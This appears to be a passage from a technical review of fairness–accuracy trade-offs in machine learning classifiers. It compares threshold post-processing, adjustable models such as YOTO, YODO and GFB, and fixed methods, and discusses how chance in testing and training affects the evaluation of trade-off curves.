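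A threshold rule can be optimal for a given fairness measure and still be indefensible. Their proof shows that the best rule for demographic parity always accepts the people with the highest probabilities, but for measures that count the benefit or harm of each decision, the best rule may accept those with the lowest. In one of their synthetic examples, a treatment helps patients who are ill and harms those who are not. Over most of the frontier, the optimal rule treated the members of one group who were least likely to be ill, because this narrowed the difference in average benefit at the smallest loss to the decision maker.

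The fifth step is an empirical claim, because real models only estimate η.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether adjusting the thresholds of a good model is enough in practice. They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and compared error rates across four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 versions each of 20 algorithms, with randomly chosen training options. The algorithms were gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone or with one of five fairness methods. Two of the five were versions of the reductions approach. They also repeated the experiment with only two racial groups and ran it on a survey of medical expenditure, for a total of 11,000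 models in 11 scenarios.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. First, researchers usually applied it to reach exact equality, while the competing methods left some gap between groups and so kept more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any allowed gap. Second, the competing methods often started from a better underlying model. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt invented unprocessing, which takes a fairness-trained model and resets its group thresholds to maximize accuracy, however large the gap.

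Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model B is 80% accurate with a gap of 5, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81%, A has the better scores, and with adjusted thresholds it should be more accurate than B at a gap of 5 points. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models for each task, selected the most accurate one on validation data, and adjusted its thresholds for tolerances in steps of one point.

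On every task, that single model matched or dominated all 1,000 models at every level of the gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Adjusting thresholds worked this well even though the fairness measure was equalized odds, which constrains two rates at once and so falls outside Wilms and Heitz's theorem.

The model that Cruz and Hardt selected used gradient boosting on all five tasks, but on three of them it also included a fairness method. On two of those tasks, the method removed correlations with the sensitive attribute, and on the third it was the grid-search version of the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may gain accuracy because they use much more computation. Their results support finding the most accurate scores by whatever means and then moving the thresholds, which is slightly different from claiming that fairness-aware training is useless.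 They left images and text for future work and did not test any of the adjustable networks.

### When the scores are wrong

FairBayes can close the parity gap even when the model's probabilities are wrong, because it chooses t by counting decisions. The errors reduce accuracy instead. Suppose a model understates the probability of everyone in group 0 of the earlier example by 0.1, with a minimum of zero. FairBayes then reaches a gap of zero at t = 0.15, accepting four people in each group. Accuracy is 70.1%, compared with 70.8% for the correct probabilities.

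Even that loss is avoidable, because the model still ranks the people in each group correctly. A developer with labelled data can try many pairs of thresholds and keep the ones that no other pair dominates. Wilms and Heitz did this with 100 × 100 combinations on Adult. Although their scores came from a logistic regression trained on only 5,000 records, the resulting curve clearly dominated that of a method that builds fairness into training.

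Changing the thresholds cannot correct a wrong ranking within a group. If a model gives 0.4 to someone whose true probability is 0.8, and 0.6 to someone in the same group whose true probability is 0.3, every threshold that accepts the first person also accepts the second. A different training method could do better if it improved the ranking. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting comes close to the true probabilities on tabular data. There is less reason to assume this for a neural network that classifies photographs, so the fifth step of the argument is weaker there.

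### The loss under equalized odds

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues, 2017) proves that correcting a model after training (post-processing) can be highly suboptimal under equalized odds, and concludes that fairness has to be part of the learning process. Later papers, including those that introduced YODO and GFB, often cite this result against post-processing.

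An invented example shows how such a loss can arise. Half of all people have a positive label. A person's group matches the label 90% of the time, and a test result matches it 80% of the time in both groups. When the two disagree, the group is more likely to match the label, so the most accurate classifier ignores the test, accepting everyone in group 1 and rejecting everyone in group 0. Someone who receives only these decisions cannot tell the members of a group apart, so they can satisfy equalized odds only by accepting both groups at the same rate, which lowers accuracy to 50%. A classifier that uses only the test satisfies equalized odds with 80% accuracy.

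The loss disappears if the developer keeps the scores. If the scores are correct probabilities, people in group 1 score 0.97 after a positive test and 0.69 after a negative one, while people in group 0 score 0.31 and 0.03. Setting the threshold at 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 accepts exactly the people who tested positive. In this example, the correction causes a loss only when the developer discards the scores first.

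This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' result that post-processing the true probabilities yields the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt describe the counterexamples as specific to certain losses and predictors, and found no sign of them in their data. Sakata and Fukuchi suspect that similar losses in accuracy occur under other fairness measures too. For demographic parity, Wilms and Heitz's theorem rules out such losses when the probabilities are known, so they can come only from poor probability estimates.

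Thresholds alone may not be able to satisfy equalized odds. Suppose the best thresholds give both groups a false positive rate of 20%, but a true positive rate of 80% in group 1 and only 60% in group 0, where the features are less informative. Moving group 1's threshold to lower its true positive rate would also change its false positive rate. One solution is to ignore the scores of a randomly chosen third of group 1 and accept 20% of them by lot. The group's true positive rate then falls to 60%, while its false positive rate stays at 20%. This makes decisions worse for group 1 without improving them for anyone in group 0. Allowing a small gap between the groups' rates can make randomization unnecessary, as a tolerance of 5 points did in an example from Cruz and Hardt.

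### Knowing the group

To use group-specific thresholds, an organization must know each person's group when making a decision, whereas a fairness penalty requires this information only during training. This is the most practical objection to such thresholds, since the organization may not have recorded people's groups, and the law may not allow their use.

The alternative is to act on whatever the features reveal about the group. Let r be the probability, given a person's features, that they belong to group 1. Pricing the gap as before, with groups of equal size, gives an optimal threshold of

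1/2 + t(2r − 1)

where η now also has to be estimated without the group. Someone who almost certainly belongs to group 1 faces a threshold of nearly 0.6 at t = 0.1. Someone with r = 0.75 faces 0.55, and someone whose features reveal nothing about the group faces 0.5. The rule is a blurred version of group thresholds, and it loses accuracy to the extent that the features leave the group uncertain.

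Wilms and Heitz found the same pattern in a trained model that did not use sex as an input, which they compared with their thresholds on Adult. They sorted people by estimated probability and examined the model's decisions at a gap of 5 points. The model had raised the cut-off for one group and lowered it for the other, though neither cut-off was sharp. A classifier can thus treat groups differently, in much the same way as explicit thresholds do, even without using the sensitive attribute at inference. This finding does not help a developer who wants to use FairBayes but has no group data.

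### YODO against a sweep of thresholds

In an appendix, Han and colleagues compared YODO with post-processing, in which they moved each group's threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The post-processing curve was jagged and covered only a limited region, while YODO's was smoother and extended further. They concluded that post-processing makes precise control difficult.

This sweep approximates the optimal rule poorly. In the example with 20 people, the range from the most accurate classifier to full parity lies between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 for group 1, where a grid with steps of 0.05 has only three values. When the groups differ in size, the optimal threshold pairs mostly fall between grid points, as with 0.574 and 0.347 on Adult. FairBayes sets thresholds without a grid and can change the gap in steps of about 0.02 percentage points on a test set with 5,000 people in each group.

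The limited region cannot be a general property of thresholds either. Accepting the same top fraction of each group always brings the parity gap to zero, apart from ties, and the most accurate thresholds mark the other end of the range. A coarse grid of thresholds could miss much of the range between these ends if the network is overconfident. For example, if 30% of men have scores above 0.95, the last step of the sweep takes their acceptance rate directly from 30% to zero.

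The two curves may not measure the same gap. Han and colleagues define their relaxed measure of demographic parity as the difference in average scores. For decisions of 0 or 1, this equals the hard gap, but for YODO's scores it is the soft gap, which can be much smaller. They do not say which gap the plot shows for YODO. Their remaining point, that thresholds require the sensitive attribute at test time, is correct and does not depend on the experiment. Whether YODO has a better trade-off curve than well-chosen thresholds on the same data remains untested.

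### Training scores that suit thresholds

If post-processing falls short because a model's scores are poor, a developer can try to train the model to produce scores better suited to post-processing. Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), which Sakata and Fukuchi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes this approach. It changes only the training and uses the same threshold search as FairBayes to make decisions.

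The method starts from a formula for the accuracy that a user regains by relaxing the tolerance from 0 to δ:

accuracy at δ = accuracy at 0 + average of |2η − 1| over everyone, counting only people whose decision changes

In the example with 20 people, accuracy at full parity is 70.8%. Relaxing the tolerance to 20 points restores the original decisions for the two people with η of 0.57 and 0.42, whose values of |2η − 1| are 0.14 and 0.16. Dividing the sum of these values by 20 gives a gain of 1.5 points, which raises accuracy to the 72.3% in the table.

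Sakata and Fukuchi infer that it helps to have scores close to the fairest thresholds, which give a gap of zero. Suppose the two people in group 1 between 0.5 and 0.6 had probabilities of 0.59 and 0.58 instead of 0.57 and 0.53. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.575 would then restore both decisions instead of neither. Each restored decision would also be worth more, because |2η − 1| grows as η moves away from 0.5.

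At full parity, the other end of the curve, the classifier refuses both people, and a refusal is more often wrong at a score of 0.59 than at 0.57. This lowers the formula's first term, the accuracy at a tolerance of zero, even as the second term rises. Scores near the fairest threshold therefore increase the accuracy gained from a small relaxation, but they don't necessarily improve the fairest classifier. Improving that classifier requires scores that are more accurate overall.

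GFB's network has two parts for each group: a transformation of the features, and a predictor that turns the transformed features into a raw output. Training works on two levels:

- **Inner level.** The predictor minimizes the prediction loss for the current transformation, so that its scores remain estimates of real probabilities.
- **Outer level.** The transformation minimizes a weighted sum of the prediction loss and a distance loss. The distance loss covers people whose scores lie between 0.5 and their group's fairest threshold, and measures how far they are from that threshold.

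Without the inner level, the network could reduce the distance loss by giving people scores near the threshold, regardless of how likely they are to have a positive label. The fairest thresholds also move whenever the scores change, so the gradient has to account for that movement. Sakata and Fukuchi replace the counts of accepted people with a smooth function, which lets them calculate how the fairest t responds to each score. Each training step updates both levels once instead of solving the inner problem completely. The known guarantee that this converges assumes the inner problem has a single, well-defined minimum, and Sakata and Fukuchi acknowledge that this assumption generally fails in practice.

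A transformation cannot add information to the features. If FairBayes had the true probabilities, GFB could at best equal it, by the same theorem that makes thresholds optimal. GFB reached a larger hypervolume than FairBayes on all four datasets that Sakata and Fukuchi tried, and any such advantage has to come from how real networks learn from limited data.

GFB handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, but not equalized odds. It also works only for two groups and two classes. Sakata and Fukuchi note that with more classes, or with groups defined by several attributes at once, the optimal classifier no longer has a simple threshold form, so there may be no single fairest threshold to guide the scores toward during training.

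## Telling a real difference between trade-off curves from chance

Many comparisons of fair classifiers depend on small differences between trade-off curves, which chance alone can produce. Taufiq and colleagues trained a single YOTO model on COMPAS, split 2,000 held-out records at random into two parts, and drew the model's curve on each part. At accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve had clearly larger fairness gaps than the other, so anyone who thought the curves came from two methods would have judged one method worse.

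Chance affects these curves in two ways. The test data are only a sample of the population, so the measured accuracy and gap differ from their population values. Training is also random, so a new run on the same data produces a different model. A larger test set makes the measurements more precise but does not reduce the randomness in training.

### The margin on accuracy

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured share can be from the true one. For n test people drawn independently from the population, the true accuracy lies within this margin of the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence:

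margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

The 0.05 is the accepted probability of being wrong, and ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. A tenth of Adult is 4,884 people, which gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points. With 600 people, roughly a tenth of COMPAS, the margin is 5.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

The inequality holds for any classifier and any population, so its margin is usually wider than necessary. The standard normal approximation gives a margin of 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n), which is 1.0 percentage point for 4,884 people and an accuracy of 85%, but this approximation is reliable only for large samples.

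Both margins apply to one model at a time. When two models classify the same test people, only the people on whom they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If two equally accurate models disagree on 5% of the 4,884 people, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points for the difference. Two models can therefore have overlapping margins and still differ by more than chance would explain.

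### Why gaps are more uncertain than accuracy

A gap is the difference between two rates, each computed from only part of the test data. The normal margins below assume that men make up 67.3% of the 4,884 people from Adult, and that 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women have high incomes, as in Zhao and Gordon's version of the data. They also assume acceptance rates of 25% for men and 8% for women, and a true positive rate of 60% for both.

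| Quantity | Men counted | Women counted | Hoeffding margin | Normal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3,287 | 1,597 | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Demographic parity gap | 3,287 | 1,597 | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 1,019 | 180 | 15.7 points | 7.8 points |

For the gaps, the Hoeffding calculation allows a 2.5% chance of error for each group's rate and adds the two margins. The 180 women with high incomes account for 11.0 points of the 15.7-point total, so testing more men would hardly help.

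Taufiq and colleagues avoid adding two margins by pairing people at random, one from each group, and averaging the differences within the pairs. This can give a tighter interval, but the number of pairs cannot exceed the size of the smaller group. For equal opportunity in this example, the method would leave out 839 of the 1,019 men.

Small test sets also make fair models look less fair than they are, because the gap is an absolute value and errors in either direction make it positive. If a model accepts exactly half of each group in the population, its true gap is zero, but its measured gap on 300 people from each group will average about 3.3 points. Measured gaps of 2 and 4 points on a tenth of COMPAS are therefore no reason to prefer one model to another.

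Sometimes the evaluator knows the sensitive attribute for only a few people and has to predict it for the rest. In Taufiq and colleagues' experiments with 50 known and about 2,500 predicted values, treating the predictions as true values gave badly misleading intervals when the predictor was less than 90% accurate. To fix this, they use the 50 people to estimate how much the gap between predicted groups differs from the gap between true groups, then correct the larger sample's result by that amount. The corrected intervals are wider but more trustworthy.

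### A confidence band for the frontier

An evaluator may want to know whether a method achieves the best trade-off that the data and model class allow, not just whether it beats another method. This best trade-off, the frontier, is unknown, so Taufiq and colleagues use one YOTO model and data held out from training to calculate a band that should contain it.

The upper edge of the band is the largest gap the frontier could plausibly have at a given accuracy. Suppose that, at one setting, the YOTO model has a measured accuracy of 84% and a parity gap of 10 points on the 4,884 people from Adult. With the Hoeffding margins above, its true accuracy is at least 82.1% and its true gap is at most 16.3 points. Each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. If both hold, a gap of 16.3 points or less is achievable at 82.1% accuracy, because this model achieves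 it, and the frontier at that accuracy cannot be higher than 16.3 points.

This argument works even if the model is badly trained. If a worse model had a measured gap of 20 points, the upper edge would be 26.3 points, which is still correct but identifies fewer poor methods.

The lower edge is harder. The same margins imply that the YOTO model's true accuracy is at most 85.9% and its true gap is at least 3.7 points. But another model with the same accuracy might have a gap of only 1 point. The calculation therefore needs a correction:

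lower edge = lowest plausible gap of the YOTO model − shortfall

The shortfall is the difference between the YOTO model's true gap and the smallest gap possible at the same accuracy. To estimate it, Taufiq and colleagues train two fixed models with randomly chosen trade-off weights. If either fixed model has a smaller gap than the YOTO model at the same or higher accuracy, they use the largest such difference as the estimate and move the whole lower edge down by that amount. Otherwise, they leave the edge unchanged.

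Comparing YOTO with two fixed models can reveal a shortfall but cannot rule one out. If the fixed models share a weakness with YOTO, such as a penalty on the soft gap instead of the hard gap, the estimate may be zero even when the true shortfall is large. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the shortfall vanishes as the training data grow, but only for a model that has the smallest possible hard gap on the training data at a required accuracy. Training with a smooth penalty may not produce such a model.

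Of the 12 curves, only the two on Adult mentioned earlier, for demographic parity and equalized odds, needed this correction.

Taufiq and colleagues also checked the bands on artificial data with a known frontier. Each person had one feature, and the label depended on whether it exceeded 0.5, with 10% of the labels flipped. The bands, based on 2,000 people, contained the true frontier for all three fairness measures. This is an easy case, since a model only has to learn a single cut-off.

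### Which methods fell outside the band

The main experiment covered Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and the Jigsaw comments, with three fairness measures on each. Taufiq and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset to calculate its bands and tried about 40 trade-offs for each competing method. A point above the band is suboptimal, because some model with the same accuracy very probably has a smaller fairness gap. A point below the band suggests that its lower edge is too high.

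| Method | Below the band | Inside | Above (suboptimal) | Above, allowing for the method's own margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOTO | 0% | 100% | 0% | not reported |
| Separately trained models with YOTO's penalty | 0% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Penalty based on a smooth estimate of the score distribution | 0% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Linear penalty | 1% | 85% | 14% | 11% |
| Reductions approach | 0% | 79% | 21% | 18% |
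| Penalty on the logarithm of the scores | 0% | 66% | 33% | 25% |
| Randomized thresholds after training | 0% | 65% | 35% | 23% |
| Adversarial training | 3% | 51% | 45% | 20% |

YOTO's perfect score is weak evidence in its favor, because the band is the YOTO model's own measured results plus a margin on each side, and its curve was almost certain to lie inside. The results for separately trained models are more informative. Almost none of these models fell below the band, so any advantage they had over YOTO was usually too small to detect, except in the two curves that needed a correction.

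The last column accounts for chance in the competing method's results as well as in YOTO's. Each point gets the highest accuracy and the smallest gap consistent with the test data, and counts as suboptimal only if it still lies above the band. For adversarial training, the share of suboptimal points falls from 45% to 20%, so over half of the original suboptimal verdicts could be due to which people were in the test set.

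The share of suboptimal points also differs greatly between datasets, which the overall shares don't show. Adversarial training had no suboptimal points on COMPAS, but between 64% and 100% on Adult, depending on the fairness measure. The small COMPAS test set may explain part of this, since fewer models count as suboptimal when the bands are wide. Even so, 55% to 75% of the points from the penalty on the logarithm of the scores were suboptimal on COMPAS. On Jigsaw, 53% of the separately trained models were suboptimal for equal opportunity, meaning that YOTO clearly did better than those models.

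Some of these detailed results disagree with the overall shares. A simple average over the 12 curves gives 7% suboptimal points for separately trained models, compared with 2% in the summary. For the reductions approach, which has detailed results only for Adult and COMPAS, the average is about 55%, compared with 21% in the summary. A different weighting could explain the discrepancy, but Taufiq and colleagues don't describe one. The share is low for separately trained models and high for adversarial training in both sets of figures, but the position of the reductions approach depends on which set is used.

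Cruz and Hardt found that adjusting thresholds was enough, but they adjusted the most accurate of 1,000 models for each task. Taufiq and colleagues, whose randomized thresholds did poorly, started from one ordinary classifier for each dataset. The two results are compatible if the quality of the scores matters more than the method of adjustment.

The 95% confidence applies to each point on the frontier separately, not to the whole curve. With 40 points per method, a few false alarms are possible even for a good method. They will tend to occur in groups because every point depends on the same people in the test set.

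### Randomness in training

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) gave early evidence of instability in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They ran each algorithm on ten random splits of the data, with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and reported "surprising variability in fairness measures" from one split to the next. A new split changes both the model and the people it is tested on, so this result mixes the two sources of chance. Some of their datasets were also tiny. The smallest, on promotions of firefighters, has 118 records. That leaves about 39 people for testing, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 22 points on accuracy.

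*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) repeated this kind of test with ten random splits of Adult and found the opposite, with most fair classifiers varying little in accuracy or fairness. Results on other datasets were similar. How much a fairness method's results vary therefore depends on the model and the data.

Changing only the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, isolates the effect of chance in training. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) did this for language models that detect toxic comments. For DeBERTa-L, a large model, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while the equalized odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, the model could look like one of the best or one of the worst compromises in the study.

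Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced this kind of variation to its source. They trained small neural networks on ACS Income, ACS Employment and CelebA, running each condition 50 times on the same data split. In one condition they varied only the initial weights, and in another only the order of the training data. They measured fairness by averaging the differences between groups in true positive and false positive rates.

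Almost all the variation came from the data order. On ACS Income, fairness rose and fell together across runs with the same order but different initial weights from one pass through the data to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94. For runs with the same initial weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. Fairness kept fluctuating after accuracy had settled, even when Ganesh and colleagues extended one run to 3,000 passes.

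This happens because each batch adjusts the weights to fit the people in it, and predictions for small groups change most easily. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the income data, and the share of them whose prediction changed during training was almost twice that of any other group. The last batches affect fairness most. When Ganesh and colleagues trained networks with different histories for one more pass through the data in the same order, the networks' fairness became nearly the same.

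This suggests that researchers can measure the variation with less compute by recording fairness after every pass of one long run. In their experiment, the distribution over passes 100 to 300 of a single run closely matched the distribution over 200 separate runs. This method needs many passes after accuracy has settled, so it would not suit YODO's two passes through Adult. YOTO and YODO also draw a random trade-off for each batch, which adds randomness that these experiments did not include.

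A speech recognition study separates the two sources of chance most clearly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained the same system with six seeds and compared error rates between groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the share of words the system got wrong varied by 4.68 points between seeds. Resampling the test recordings for a single run gave an interval 1.76 points wide.

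In a separate test on accents, increasing the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates nine times narrower. The ratio's standard deviation across seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. These figures do not carry over to classifiers of tabular data, but the same logic applies to any model whose training is random.

The size of the training data also matters. For linear regression, Fallah and colleagues prove a bound on how far the groups' errors can differ from the intended point on the frontier, and the bound holds for all points at once. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people from each group.

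Some fixed models hardly vary between seeds. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a post-processing method based on logistic regression with 20 seeds. The largest change in any group's rates was half a percentage point, in a group of 778 people. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so different seeds lead to almost the same model. Neural networks have many solutions, but they can also be fairly stable. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) trained one with a fairness method on tabular data, using five seeds and the same split, and found standard deviations of 0.004 in accuracy and 0.006 in its parity measure.

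### How large a difference has to be

The standard deviation across runs can be used to test whether two methods differ when each has been run once. If each method's results have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the two methods perform equally well on average, that difference stays within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, about 95% of the time. Ginjala and colleagues use this threshold for speech systems. With a σ of 0.4 points, as in the five runs above, two accuracies must differ by more than 1.1 points to exceed the threshold. Averaging k runs of each method divides the threshold by √k.

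Some evaluations repeat their runs. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied each method to each task 20 times, with a new random split each time, and averaged the results.

Averages can hide differences between groups in a single run. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained 1,001 models on each of 100 splits. The average error was steady across splits, but in some individual runs the false positive rate was more than 3 points higher for white people, the reverse of the usual gap.

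Repeated runs don't make a comparison fair if one method was tuned more carefully, because an advantage over a poorly tuned baseline can persist across every seed and still be weak evidence about the method. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that the choice of optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and its step size affected both accuracy and fairness in image classifiers. Most of the specialized fairness methods did not significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training.

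Choosing the best runs after seeing the results creates another false advantage. Suppose five runs all have a true gap of 5 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest of the five measured gaps will average about 2.7 points. A curve built only from the undominated models of many runs looks better than it should for the same reason, unless the evaluator selects the models on one set of data and measures them on another.

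An adjustable model's whole curve comes from a single training run, so chance in that run can shift all of it. A YODO curve that beats 20 fixed models at all 20 positions is therefore much weaker evidence than 20 independent wins. Measuring how far the curve shifts by chance requires training the adjustable model repeatedly.

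## How adjustable and fixed models compare on tables and images

Sakata and Fukuchi trained their new method, GFB, and four other methods five times each, so their results show how much whole trade-off curves vary by chance. YOTO had the lowest hypervolume on all four of their datasets. This seems to contradict two earlier studies, in which one adjustable model did about as well as a set of fixed ones, but the studies measured different things. Researchers also use the word "stability" for several different properties.

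### Four senses of stability

A developer could call an adjustable method stable because:

1. its trade-off curve is smooth, so a small change of setting causes only a small change in accuracy and gap;
2. the gap falls steadily as the setting rises, so a user who asks for more fairness never gets less;
3. training it again with a different seed gives nearly the same curve;
4. few individual decisions flip back and forth as the setting rises.

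A method can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model always accepts five of the ten people in group 1. In group 0, which also has ten people, it accepts Ana and Ben at a low fairness setting, Ana, Carl and Dina at a medium one, and all four at a high one. The gap in acceptance rates falls evenly from 30 to 20 to 10 percentage points, but Ben is accepted, then refused, then accepted again. So the smooth curves Han and colleagues reported for YODO are evidence of stability only in the first sense.

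Adjusting each group's decision threshold, as FairBayes and GFB do, gives the strongest guarantees. As the tolerance tightens, one group's threshold only rises and the other's only falls, so nobody's decision changes more than once. The signed gap can move in only one direction, even among people outside the sample used to set the thresholds. The absolute gap among new people can still grow at the strictest settings if the signed gap has already passed zero, putting the other group ahead. Choosing at random between two fixed models also changes each decision at most once, provided the developer stores one random number per person.

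YOTO and YODO have no such guarantee. In the two-weight scorer that illustrated YODO, the raw output changes at a constant rate with the position α, so it crosses the threshold at most once. With hidden layers, the output can cross it more than once, as in the loan example, where a mixed network refused an applicant whom the networks at both ends approved. Nothing keeps the individual decisions of separately trained fixed models consistent from one λ to the next.

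None of the three studies counted these reversals. Han and colleagues came closest by tracking the scores of individual CelebA photographs as α rose, but the overall tendency they describe could have any number of exceptions.

### Five methods on four datasets

Sakata and Fukuchi compared two fixed methods with three adjustable ones. The fixed methods were EPO, which trains toward a chosen ratio of losses, and FairBiNN, which trains some layers of a network for accuracy and others for fairness. The adjustable methods were YOTO, FairBayes and GFB.

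| Dataset | Label to predict | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Attractive | Men and women |
| UTKFace | Aged 30 or over | Men and women |
| Adult | Income of $50,000 or more | Men and women |
| COMPAS | Rearrest within two years | White defendants and all others |

For photographs, every method used ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, followed by a two-layer classifier. For tables, the ready-made model TARTE turned each record into a list of numbers, and each method trained a network on top of it, with seven layers for Adult and five for COMPAS.

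Sakata and Fukuchi evaluated ten settings per method and seed, measuring accuracy and the demographic parity gap in actual decisions. An adjustable method therefore needed five training runs per dataset, while a fixed method needed 50. For FairBayes and GFB, the settings were ten evenly spaced tolerances, from zero to the gap of the most accurate thresholds. For YOTO, they chose ten target gaps in the same way and searched for the λ that came closest to each. EPO's ten preferences ranged from favoring accuracy to favoring fairness.

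### Inverted hypervolume

A model doesn't affect the ordinary hypervolume if another model on the same curve dominates it, so a method could return one good model and nine useless ones and still get a high score. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore added the inverted hypervolume, which penalizes poor models and is better when smaller. Its reference point is near the best corner, where accuracy is high and the gap is zero. Each model forms a rectangle with that reference point, and the inverted hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together.

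Take the two models used earlier to explain hypervolume, and put the new reference point at accuracy 0.85 and gap 0:

- accuracy 0.80, gap 0.10: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005
- accuracy 0.75, gap 0.02: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002
- overlap of the two rectangles: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

The inverted hypervolume is 0.006. If a third setting gives an accuracy of 0.74 and a gap of 0.15, both worse than those of the other two models, the ordinary hypervolume stays at 0.014, but the inverted hypervolume rises to 0.11 × 0.15 = 0.0165.

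Adding a model, even a good one, can only raise the inverted hypervolume, so the measure also favors methods that cover a short stretch of the frontier. A low value is therefore impressive only when the ordinary hypervolume is high.

Before computing either measure, Sakata and Fukuchi rescaled accuracy and gap so that the extreme results on each dataset became 0 and 1. They placed each reference point at least a ninth of the scale beyond its corner, which makes the highest possible hypervolume about 1.23 or more. The numbers are therefore not percentage points and cannot be compared between datasets. Moving the reference points closer or farther did not change the hypervolume ranking on CelebA and Adult, and changed it only slightly on the other two datasets.

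### The results

Each figure below is a mean over five seeds with its standard deviation. For hypervolume, larger is better:

| Dataset | EPO (fixed) | FairBiNN (fixed) | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 ± 0.060 | 0.692 ± 0.045 | 0.607 ± 0.146 | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.820 ± 0.005 |
| UTKFace | 0.846 ± 0.024 | 0.888 ± 0.024 | 0.748 ± 0.078 | 0.820 ± 0.020 | 0.858 ± 0.025 |
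| Adult | 0.724 ± 0.072 | 0.755 ± 0.055 | 0.649 ± 0.047 | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.801 ± 0.038 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 ± 0.060 | 0.841 ± 0.074 | 0.644 ± 0.133 | 0.760 ± 0.084 | 0.816 ± 0.038 |

For inverted hypervolume, smaller is better:

| Dataset | EPO (fixed) | FairBiNN (fixed) | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.456 ± 0.180 | 0.383 ± 0.057 | 0.322 ± 0.228 | 0.262 ± 0.017 | 0.227 ± 0.003 |
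| UTKFace | 0.444 ± 0.383 | 0.258 ± 0.060 | 0.156 ± 0.058 | 0.156 ± 0.016 | 0.101 ± 0.019 |
| Adult | 0.480 ± 0.054 | 0.351 ± 0.035 | 0.431 ± 0.076 | 0.253 ± 0.027 | 0.251 ± 0.028 |
| COMPAS | 0.221 ± 0.036 | 0.216 ± 0.048 | 0.366 ± 0.109 | 0.172 ± 0.032 | 0.140 ± 0.030 |

GFB has the highest hypervolume on CelebA and Adult, and FairBiNN has the highest on UTKFace and COMPAS. GFB also has the lowest inverted hypervolume on every dataset, although its lead over FairBayes on Adult is negligible. Adjustable methods therefore do not have to perform worse than fixed ones. Even FairBayes, which only moves thresholds, has a higher hypervolume than both fixed methods on Adult and a lower inverted hypervolume than both on all four datasets.

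FairBiNN leads on UTKFace and COMPAS because it reaches smaller gaps. At gaps both methods reach, Sakata and Fukuchi found GFB about as accurate or more accurate. GFB can close the gap in the sample used to set its thresholds, but not reliably among new people. If that sample and the test data each contain 300 people from each group, and the model accepts about half of them, thresholds that close the gap in the first sample leave an average gap of about 4.6 points in the test data. A network that gives nearly everyone the same decision has almost no gap in any sample, so a fixed method can reach smaller gaps by giving up accuracy.

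EPO's inverted hypervolume is high partly because the method had to cover a wide range of preferences. A preference at the fairness end puts little or no weight on accuracy and can produce a nearly useless model. The tolerances for FairBayes and GFB stop at parity, so neither method has to produce a model that extreme.

### What the five seeds show

On CelebA, the standard deviation of hypervolume across seeds was 0.005 for GFB and 0.146 for YOTO. YOTO also varied more than any other method on UTKFace and COMPAS, though not on Adult. YOTO uses a single training run for each curve, but this cannot fully explain its variation, because FairBayes and GFB do the same.

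When two methods are each averaged over five runs and have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, the earlier threshold for a real difference becomes roughly 1.96 × √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/5), which is slightly too low for so few runs. GFB's lead over YOTO exceeds the threshold on all four datasets. FairBayes's lead over YOTO clearly exceeds it on Adult (0.136, with a threshold of 0.055) and barely exceeds it on UTKFace, but falls below it on CelebA (0.119, with a threshold of 0.130) and COMPAS. FairBiNN's lead over GFB is just below the threshold on UTKFace and far below it on COMPAS (0.025, with a threshold of 0.073).

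Sakata and Fukuchi also published the quartiles of the seed-by-seed differences between GFB and each other method. With five seeds, the quartiles are normally the second, third and fourth smallest differences. GFB's hypervolume was higher than YOTO's in at least four of the five seeds on every dataset.

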